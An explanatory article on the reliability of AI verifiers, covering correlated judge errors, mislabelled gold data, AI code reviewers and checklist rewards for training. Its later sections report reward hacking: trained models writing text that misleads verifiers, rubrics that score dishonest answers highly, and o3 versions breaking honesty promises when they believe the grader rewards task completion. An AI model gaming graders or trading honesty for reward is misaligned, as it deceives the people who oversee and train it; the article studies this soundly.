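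| Verifiers | Average correlation of errors | Independent verifiers they count as |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 |
| 21 configurations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small open ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

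Kohli's nine models were 72.0% accurate by majority vote on the main dataset. Independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%, and more sophisticated weighting of the votes recovered at most 11% of that shortfall. The best single model scored 71.8% on the main dataset and beat the majority vote on the other two by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

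The three strongest models in Hossain and colleagues' tests came from different companies and were right 92% of the time on average, but they tended to fail on the same pairs, so mixing companies did not help much. In *SynthAVE*, by contrast, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Choosing models from different families is an easy precaution, but the evidence that it makes their errors independent is poor.

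A group with a higher effective number of verifiers can have a less accurate majority vote. On the RewardBench dataset, the mixed group of eleven had an effective number of 3.8 and the three leading models had 1.4, but the three models' majority vote was more accurate (93.3% against 91.5%). The mixed group did better on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. Adding weak verifiers can lower accuracy even when their errors differ from the others', because they make so many.

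Shared errors weaken a second opinion most when flaws are rare. In the running example, 32% of the first verifier's flags were right. Suppose a second verifier of the same quality checks the 140 flagged outputs, and the developer keeps only the flags it confirms. If the two verifiers' errors are independent, 81% of the remaining flags are right. If their errors correlate at 0.56 among both correct and flawed outputs, the second verifier repeats 60% of the false alarms, and only 43% of the remaining flags are right.

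Rao and Callison-Burch found this kind of repetition between very different systems. On the most confident errors of Jev, the classifier that writes no text, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For Perplexity's Decider, another classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Letting a classifier handle the cases it is sure of and a language model handle the rest saves money, but this was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single verifier, even with cut-offs chosen in hindsight.

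RuVerBench's results are more encouraging. The mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on trajectories. If overlap means the errors two models share divided by the errors either makes, 16.1% corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.2, and three such verifiers would be about as useful as two whose errors were independent. Peng and colleagues used concrete criteria and removed ambiguous ones, which leaves fewer cases that mislead every model in the same way.

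Shared errors also make comparisons look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues drew samples of 100 pairs with ten verdicts each. For one category of question, a test that treated the 1,000 verdicts as independent found a significant difference in 79% of samples, while a test that treated each pair as one observation found a significant difference in 52%. The second test corrects the problem without requiring more verdicts.

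### Preference for a model's own outputs

Dorner and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found that models rate their own outputs more favourably than those of other models. Shared errors alone could produce this effect. A model that has learned a false claim will tend to write it and later approve it, even if it doesn't identify the text as its own or favour its style. In the extreme case, a verifier that graded answers by comparing them with its own would give itself full marks and mark a better model wrong on every question that only the better model got right. Dorner and colleagues prove that such a verifier ranks a set of binary classifiers in exactly the wrong order if each is right wherever the verifier is right and in some other cases.

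Evidence from newer models is sparse and does not show a large, general self-preference. Gonzalez and colleagues found almost none among models that graded proofs. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma 4 31B underrated the older Gemma 3 relative to Qwen by about 16 points, and the outside verifier, Mistral Large, did so by about 17, so the bias was not caused by a preference for the verifier's own family. However, the two Gemma models are a generation apart, so the result is weak evidence about how a model checks text it has just written.

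To test for self-preference, a developer can use human labels to compare the verifier's rates of misses and false alarms on its own outputs with those on other models' outputs. Comparing average scores is not enough, because the model's own outputs may be better. A higher miss rate on its own outputs matters even if it comes from the model making the same factual error when writing and grading, rather than from self-preference, because flawed outputs get through either way.

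### Making verifiers agree

If verifiers disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear, so rewriting it seems a natural fix. *Agreement Without Alignment*, by Sangdo Han and Moonsoo Kim (October 2026), tested whether such rewriting also brings verifiers' grades closer to people's. Five verifiers (Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) graded news summaries (SummEval), medical conversations (HealthBench) and chatbot replies (USR).

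The procedure divides each rubric into small criteria, 75 in total. All five verifiers apply them to a development set, and the software selects the criteria they disagree on most, at most five per rubric and never more than half. Opus then sees the disputed cases and the verifiers' reasons, but no human labels, and rewrites each selected criterion once. Where possible, it also adds examples on which all five verifiers agreed.

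Any rewriting with examples might raise agreement, so Han and Kim added a control in which Opus rewrote the same number of randomly chosen other criteria in the same way. The table shows agreement among the verifiers as Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance). Agreement with people is measured by rank correlation for the first and third datasets and by F1 score for the second.

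| Dataset and measure | Original rubric | Disputed criteria rewritten | Random others rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval: among verifiers | 0.577 | 0.646 | 0.572 |
| SummEval: with experts | 0.501 | 0.494 | 0.516 |
| HealthBench: among verifiers | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.359 |
| HealthBench: with physicians | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
| USR: among verifiers | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.678 |
| USR: with annotators | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.748 |

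On SummEval, rewriting the disputed criteria raised alpha by 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092), and rewriting the others did not raise it, so disagreement was a sign that a criterion's wording mattered. But agreement with the experts changed by only −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the standards Han and Kim had set in advance.

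The likely reason, as in the earlier example of "concise", is that nothing in the procedure shows which reading of an unclear criterion the human raters used. On all three datasets, the verifiers' judgments were slightly further from the human raters' after Opus rewrote the disputed criteria than after it rewrote random ones. Each difference could be due to chance, though only barely for SummEval.

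HealthBench was a weak test because the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of its items. Opus also came from the same family as three of the five verifiers, which may have made them especially likely to interpret its wording the same way. The interval on SummEval allows for a small gain, so the study doesn't prove that rewriting never helps, but it does show that a developer can't use agreement among verifiers in place of labels. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear criteria, then using a few human labels or the raters' original instructions to decide what each criterion should mean.

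One criterion, which passes a medical reply only if it asks no follow-up questions, led two verifiers to make the same error. In a preliminary test, Haiku and GPT-6 Luna both passed a reply that consisted entirely of follow-up questions. Haiku correctly wrote in its explanation that the reply should fail, but then marked the criterion "met" because the fault was present. A criterion that describes a fault should therefore state which answer means the output is bad.

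Verifiers can also agree with one another for reasons unrelated to rewriting. On all seven of Rao and Callison-Burch's datasets with graded scales, they agreed more with each other than with the human labels. On learners' essays, the average weighted kappa was 0.38 among Jev and the language models and 0.18 between them and the human labels.

### When the gold label is wrong

All these measurements treat human labels as correct. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) tested models on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and GPT-6 Astra reached the right final answer on 49. Several answers first marked wrong were in fact right, because the human solutions contained errors. Experts who graded olympiad proofs also missed errors that verifiers later found.

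A few wrong labels distort a verifier's measured sensitivity most when real errors are rare. Suppose experts recognise all 50 flawed outputs among 1,000 but also mislabel 2% of the 950 correct ones as flawed. They have then labelled 69 outputs as flawed, 19 of which are correct. A perfect verifier would flag only the other 50, so its measured sensitivity would be 72%, and a developer might reject it in favour of one that repeats the experts' mistakes.

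Correcting the flag rate doesn't solve this problem. Measured against the same labels, the 90% verifier from the earlier example would seem to have a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 90%. With its flag rate of 14%, the corrected estimate is (0.14 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.68 + 0.9 − 1), or 6.9%, which is the share that the experts would call flawed. The true share is 5%.

Wrong labels can make independent errors look shared. If several verifiers are each right 96% of the time, their errors are independent, and 4% of the dataset's labels are wrong, each verifier will appear to be right 92% of the time. On nearly every mislabelled item, all of them will seem to make the same mistake, so their apparent errors will correlate at about 0.46. The three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' tests were 92% accurate, and their errors correlated at 0.56.

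Wrong labels could therefore explain much of the correlation, though this calculation doesn't show that their labels were wrong. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of label noise on the ten weaker verifiers and found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels moved the correlation only from 0.21 to 0.23. That test is less informative about strong verifiers, which make so few apparent errors that wrong labels can account for a large part of them. Experts could help settle the question by rereading the pairs on which all three leading models contradicted the label. The low overlap in RuVerBench also fits the label-error explanation, because two groups labelled every item and Peng and colleagues resolved their disagreements.

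Labeling this carefully is slow. The RuVerBench labels took about 500 hours of skilled work for 2,458 items, or about 12 minutes each. A faster method is to reread only the cases where the verifier and the label disagree, but this can only raise the verifier's score, because mistakes that the verifier shares with the annotators are never reviewed. Rereading a random sample of the agreements as well would show how common those shared mistakes are.

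## Code review and training rewards need different error rates

The harm from a verifier's mistakes depends on how its verdicts are used. In code review, a false alarm wastes a programmer's time and may lead them to ignore the tool, while a miss leaves one bug in one program. In training, a false alarm only lowers one answer's score, but a miss can reward the model for an error and make that error more common.

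### CriticGPT

OpenAI's CriticGPT, a code critic built on a GPT-4 model, was an early example of the trade-off between these two kinds of error. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then compared several critiques of the code, rating whether each one caught the known bug, whether it covered all serious problems, and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

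Inserted bugs made the ratings more reliable, because raters agreed more often when they had a description of a real bug to look for. But these bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot than the ones ChatGPT produced by itself.

Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience spent about 50 minutes on each review and caught fewer inserted bugs than either CriticGPT or an ordinary ChatGPT model. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason is that people working alone wrote fewer comments.

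Critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. To control the length, the software generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length bonus × number of comments.

A larger bonus selects longer critiques. McAleese and colleagues write that they don't know which bonus size would be best for producing training data. When contractors edited CriticGPT's comments, the edited critiques were about as comprehensive as the model's own. They contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than the model's critiques, but more than human reviews.

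CriticGPT also found errors in ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called flawless. In 24% of the cases where it reported a problem, a second person who read the critique lowered the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second rater did so 6% of the time. The comparison probably makes the critic look slightly better than it is, because a confident critique can persuade a reader even when it is wrong.

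### OpenAI's deployed reviewer

CriticGPT read short pieces of code in isolation. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that is part of OpenAI's coding model Codex and can search the whole repository and run the code. Most earlier tools gave the model only the diff (the changed lines), perhaps with a little surrounding code. Suppose a change makes a function return milliseconds instead of seconds. The diff looks fine, but a file outside it may still treat the result as seconds. A reviewer that sees only the diff can either miss the problem or guess at it, and many such guesses will be false alarms.

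This may be why GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when OpenAI gave it access to the repository and let it run code. Training the model specifically for review improved the results further.

Changing a given model's instructions still reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. A developer can ask the model to report only the most critical and certain problems, or as many problems as possible. OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall (another name for sensitivity) in exchange for higher precision. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers bypass noisy tools, which then catch nothing.

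### When a comment is worth making

They express the aim as a formula for the expected value of one comment:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a true finding saves 10 units, checking a comment costs 2 and a false alarm does a further 5 units of damage, for instance through an unnecessary change. If a comment is right with probability p, its value is 10p − 2 − 5(1 − p), or 15p − 7. It pays only if p is above 7/15, about 47%. In general, the threshold is

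(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm).

With the other two costs fixed, the threshold depends heavily on how serious the problem is:

| Suspected problem | Saving if the comment is right | Comment pays if right more than |
|---|---|---|
| Typo in a code comment | 1 | Never |
| Ordinary bug | 10 | 47% of the time |
| Serious bug | 50 | 13% of the time |
| Security hole | 200 | 3% of the time |

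A single confidence cut-off for all comments would therefore be a mistake. OpenAI's reviewer should report a possible security hole even when its warning is probably wrong, and should leave out even those typos it is certain about.

The threshold applies to each additional comment, and average precision can stay above it even when some comments aren't worth making. If a reviewer makes 40 comments about ordinary bugs and 30 are right, the comments are worth 30 × 8 − 10 × 7, or 170 units. Suppose new instructions produce 20 more comments, of which 5 are right. Overall precision is still 58%, above the 47% threshold, but the new comments reduce the total value by 65 units.

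The threshold is harder to reach when errors are rare. The 90% accurate verifier from the earlier example, whose flags were right 32% of the time, would lose about 2 units per comment on ordinary bugs.

The time needed to check a comment is also hard to estimate. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) says that even experienced engineers find it hard to judge comments on code they don't maintain. Several times she dismissed a Codex comment on her own code as wrong, then found after an hour's work that it was right. Someone who checks for two minutes might have rejected those comments, and the formula has no term for correct comments that are rejected.

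### What field data can and can't show

As of October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of those written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code after 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests.

These percentages don't measure the reviewer's precision, because an author may change correct code to satisfy the reviewer or leave a real bug for later. The gap between 46% and 53% may exist because Codex's code contains fewer real bugs, which would make more of the comments false alarms. The reviewer may also understand that code less well, or people may take less care over code they didn't write.

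The larger problem is that these rates don't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses. Trębacz and colleagues conclude from the similar rates that the reviewer remains about as effective on AI-written code. But Codex both wrote and reviewed that code, so it could overlook the same bugs in both roles without affecting either percentage. OpenAI's test on known bugs has a similar gap. Its bugs come from an earlier review model's comments that people had confirmed, so it leaves out any bug that model missed. Even on this test, the reviewer found a larger share of the known bugs in human-written code than in Codex's code.

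Trębacz and colleagues also report fewer bug fixes after merging, which would be better evidence about misses, but they give no figures.

Anthropic published similar data in March 2026. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system in which several agents search for bugs in parallel, then verify the findings to remove false alarms before anyone reads them. This moves some of the checking from people to machines. A review takes about 20 minutes and usually costs $15 to $25. The share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. That is encouraging, but the 1% excludes wrong comments that engineers silently ignored, and Anthropic doesn't report how many bugs the system missed either.

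Studies of public projects show how much acceptance rates depend on the definition of acceptance. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) counted comment threads that someone had marked as resolved. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) looked only at comments by the tool CodeRabbit that developers had given feedback on.

| Tool | Comments | Counted as accepted | Share |
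|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 45,668 | Thread marked as resolved | 72.9% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | Thread marked as resolved | 67.2% |
| Codex | 2,267 | Thread marked as resolved | 54.8% |
| CodeRabbit | 31,073 | Developer's feedback accepts the comment | 36.4% |

The table doesn't show that Copilot is twice as accurate as CodeRabbit, because a developer can mark a thread as resolved without changing anything, and unresolved comments are not always wrong. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions and found that in 114 the developer had accepted the comment but not closed the thread. In 67 the agent's suggestion was incorrect, and in 112 the developer had chosen the design deliberately. The tools also comment on different things. Functional defects made up 88.6% of Codex's resolved comments but 18.1% of Copilot's, which often concerned documentation or style.

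### Tests that count the misses

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) counted the bugs that AI agents missed in code review. They started with bugs that developers of open-source Python projects had already fixed, traced each faulty line back to the pull request that introduced it, and asked the agents to review that request. The main test has 174 such cases.

The best agents, based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about 33% of the known bugs. They found 46% and 49% of the high-severity bugs, but only about 26% to 27% of the medium-severity ones. The commercial tool Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the known bugs, even though verifiers judged 78.0% of its comments useful. A team that looked only at how developers reacted to the comments could easily overestimate how well the tool protects against bugs.

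A detection rate of 33% is better than it sounds, because all these bugs had got past whatever review the projects did at the time. Newer models may do better. But the test was easier because Claude Opus 4.5 had removed bugs it classified as impossible to detect from the code. The scores also depend on model verifiers, one of which agreed with the majority of three experts on 71.7% of 60 comments.

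Having an agent criticise and revise its own review raised both detection and usefulness for all four models tested, so improving one doesn't always worsen the other. But in the first version of the benchmark, *CR-Bench* (2026), agents that tried to find every hidden issue produced many spurious findings for each real one.

In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) measured the share of problems raised by human reviewers that AI reviewers also find. They turned the human comments into software tests. A coding agent revises the code using only the AI's review, and the review succeeds if the revised code passes those tests. Four tools, including Claude Code and Codex, together solved about 40% of the tasks.

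This method allows for different wording of the same complaint, but it can be too strict about the remedy. In one case, a human reviewer asked for a text field without a length limit. Claude Code correctly warned that the 200-character limit could cause failures, but suggested raising it to 400. The test required an unlimited field, so the review failed. That result is reasonable when measuring useful advice, but it wrongly counts the problem as missed.

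### From criterion verdicts to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a request, a verifier scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, give a common formula for turning a checklist into such a score:

reward = sum of the weights of all criteria answered yes / sum of the positive weights.

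Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, recommend adding negative "pitfall" criteria for frequent or dangerous errors.

Suppose a checklist for the bus summary gives 50 points for the main result, 30 for the warning that the cause is uncertain, and 20 for correct dates, and deducts 60 for an invented figure. The table shows the rewards for four summaries under three verifiers. The first makes no mistakes, the second never awards the points for correct dates, and the third overlooks the invented figure.

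| Summary | No mistakes | False alarm on all dates | Invented figure missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no faults | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| B: contains an invented figure | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| C: omits the warning | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| D: omits the warning and the main result | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.575 | 0.375 | 0.725 |

GRPO, a widely used training method, compares each reward with the group's average. The false alarm lowers all four rewards and the average by 0.2, so it has no effect on what the model learns. The miss moves summary B from below the average to well above it, so training now encourages the model to invent figures.

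This helps explain why OpenAI accepts over-sensitive verifiers in training. Trębacz and colleagues write that the priority there is to catch as many potential mistakes as possible. The verifier can also use extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer has to infer what the developer wanted. No person has to check each flag in training, so the checking cost in their formula is zero, which lowers the threshold in the example from 47% to 33%. If the false-alarm cost also drops from 5 to 1, the threshold falls to 9%.

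Over-sensitivity in a verifier is harmless in training only if it affects all answers alike. If the verifier wrongly rejects calculated percentages, such as a 15% rise in ridership, the model will learn to leave them out. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model can become overly cautious or stylised in this way, and they advise against using one verifier for both code review and training rewards. Even when false alarms affect every answer, they do harm if an answer must pass all criteria to earn a reward, because every reward is then zero and the model learns nothing from that request.

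A weighted sum also lets summary B keep a reward of 0.4 despite its invented figure. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) therefore separates hard rules, which make an answer unacceptable if broken, from principles that an answer can meet to some degree.

### Gains from checklist rewards

Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, tested checklist rewards on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each of 130,000 user requests, four small models wrote answers of varying quality, and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B listed the ways an answer could fail, with a weight for each. The large model then scored two new answers from 0 to 100 on every criterion, averaging 25 attempts. If a program could check a criterion exactly, its result counted for half the score on that criterion. They kept the 40% of pairs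 with the largest difference on any one criterion and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the answer with the higher weighted score.

The table compares this with the same large model scoring answers without a checklist, and with Skywork, a reward model trained on preferences. All figures are percentages.

| Training signal | InFoBench | FollowBench, all constraints met | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
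|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Large model, no checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Large model with checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

On a fifth benchmark, IFEval, the checklist raised the score by 1.3 points, while both alternatives did worse than the original model. The comparison with the large model alone is the most informative because only the checklist differed and the judge was the same. The checklist was the safer choice for following detailed instructions, but Skywork did better on the two tests of general conversation, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, so the paper's title is overstated.

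In early experiments, the model sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer, which apparently satisfied many criteria. Viswanathan and colleagues added a criterion to every checklist requiring the response to address the request directly.

### Better judgments don't always train better models

On RewardBench, the usual test of how often a judge picks the better of two answers, Skywork scored 89.9% on hard chat questions and 98.1% on reasoning, while the checklist method scored 80.7% and 88.5%. Yet the model trained with the checklist method followed instructions better than the one trained with Skywork.

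Zhang, Li and colleagues (September 2026) studied this mismatch by having the verifier either mark each criterion true or false or rate it from 0 to 10, changing nothing else. With GPT-OSS-20B as the verifier, ratings were less accurate in all four settings but produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons, probably because they create fewer ties. If six of eight answers get the same reward, training can't distinguish among those six, even if every verdict is right.

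Most of the improvements were small, between 0.005 and 0.032 on a 0-to-1 scale. With the weaker Qwen2.5-3B as the verifier, ratings did better in only three of eight comparisons. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, also graded the final answers and supplied a third of the votes for the gold labels, so both measurements partly depend on its judgments.

Checking all criteria in one call made the small verifier more lenient, and training this way produced the better model in only six of 16 comparisons. Giving the verdict before the explanation worked best in 12 of 16 settings. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a weak verifier's mistaken explanation can lead it to the wrong verdict.

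Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small verifiers to imitate GPT-OSS-120B. Some reasoned before giving a score and others did not, but both kinds agreed with GPT-OSS-120B to a similar degree on a fixed test set. When the verifiers that did not reason supplied the rewards for training other models, those rewards kept rising while GPT-OSS-120B's scores for the same models began to fall. Giving these verifiers rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B did not solve the problem.

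Models trained with the reasoning verifiers got very high scores from GPT-OSS-120B, partly because they had learned to write text that misleads verifiers. This text also misled verifiers that had played no part in their training. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons judged by GPT-4.1. So a second verifier is not a sufficient check on the first, and someone has to read the outputs.

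### Rubrics that reward dishonest answers

A verifier can also apply a rubric correctly and reward the wrong answer because the rubric is faulty. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, looked for such rubrics using questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. One question asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The evidence contains no trials on preventing infection and no such probability, so an honest answer has to explain that the figure can't be derived. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for the answer "0.0%", as if a lack of trials proved a lack of effect. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

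In each test, a model writes a rubric from the question and the evidence. Claude Opus 5 writes an answer designed to score well, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scores it alongside an honest answer. Opus 5 then checks the answer it wrote against a prepared list of permitted and prohibited claims. The rubric fails if a dishonest answer scores at least as high as the honest one.

Across 150 questions, the rate at which this happened ranged from 8% for rubrics written by Opus 5 to 26% for those written by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 especially difficult questions, the range was 36% to 98%, while rubrics based on the prepared lists never failed. Those lists already state that the question is unanswerable, which the other rubric writers had to work out. Telling the writers to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced failures on the difficult questions, for example from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, but didn't eliminate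 them.

The exact rates are uncertain. When Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, answers and scores fixed and changed only the model that checked for dishonesty, the failure rate was 33% with Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol. The main results all relied on Opus 5, so the true rates may be higher. The experiment also involved no training, so it shows that high-scoring dishonest answers exist but doesn't measure how often a model in training would find them.

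### Learning what the grader wants

Training can also change what a model aims for. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model does what it believes its grader rewards, even against its developer's wishes. Normally, following the grader looks the same as following the developer, because a good grader rewards what the developer wants. To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other, these preferences are reversed.

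Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor. The models were an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from the same reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards task completion | Broke it, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
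| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 points early in training and 78 points late. A milder test used documents about coding style, such as whether users or graders prefer a certain kind of loop. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on. The results changed little when the documents gave conflicting preferences to two other parties, such as users and developers.

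In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-120B with a version trained to cheat on tests. On average, the original shifted its behaviour 33 points towards the grader's supposed preference, while the cheating version shifted 86 points.

The percentages come from intermediate versions of o3, so they don't describe a released model, and the trend was clearer on some tasks than on others. When the late version believed that its grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise 9% of the time. A developer who saw only that result would have had little reason to suspect that the model's honesty depended on the grader.
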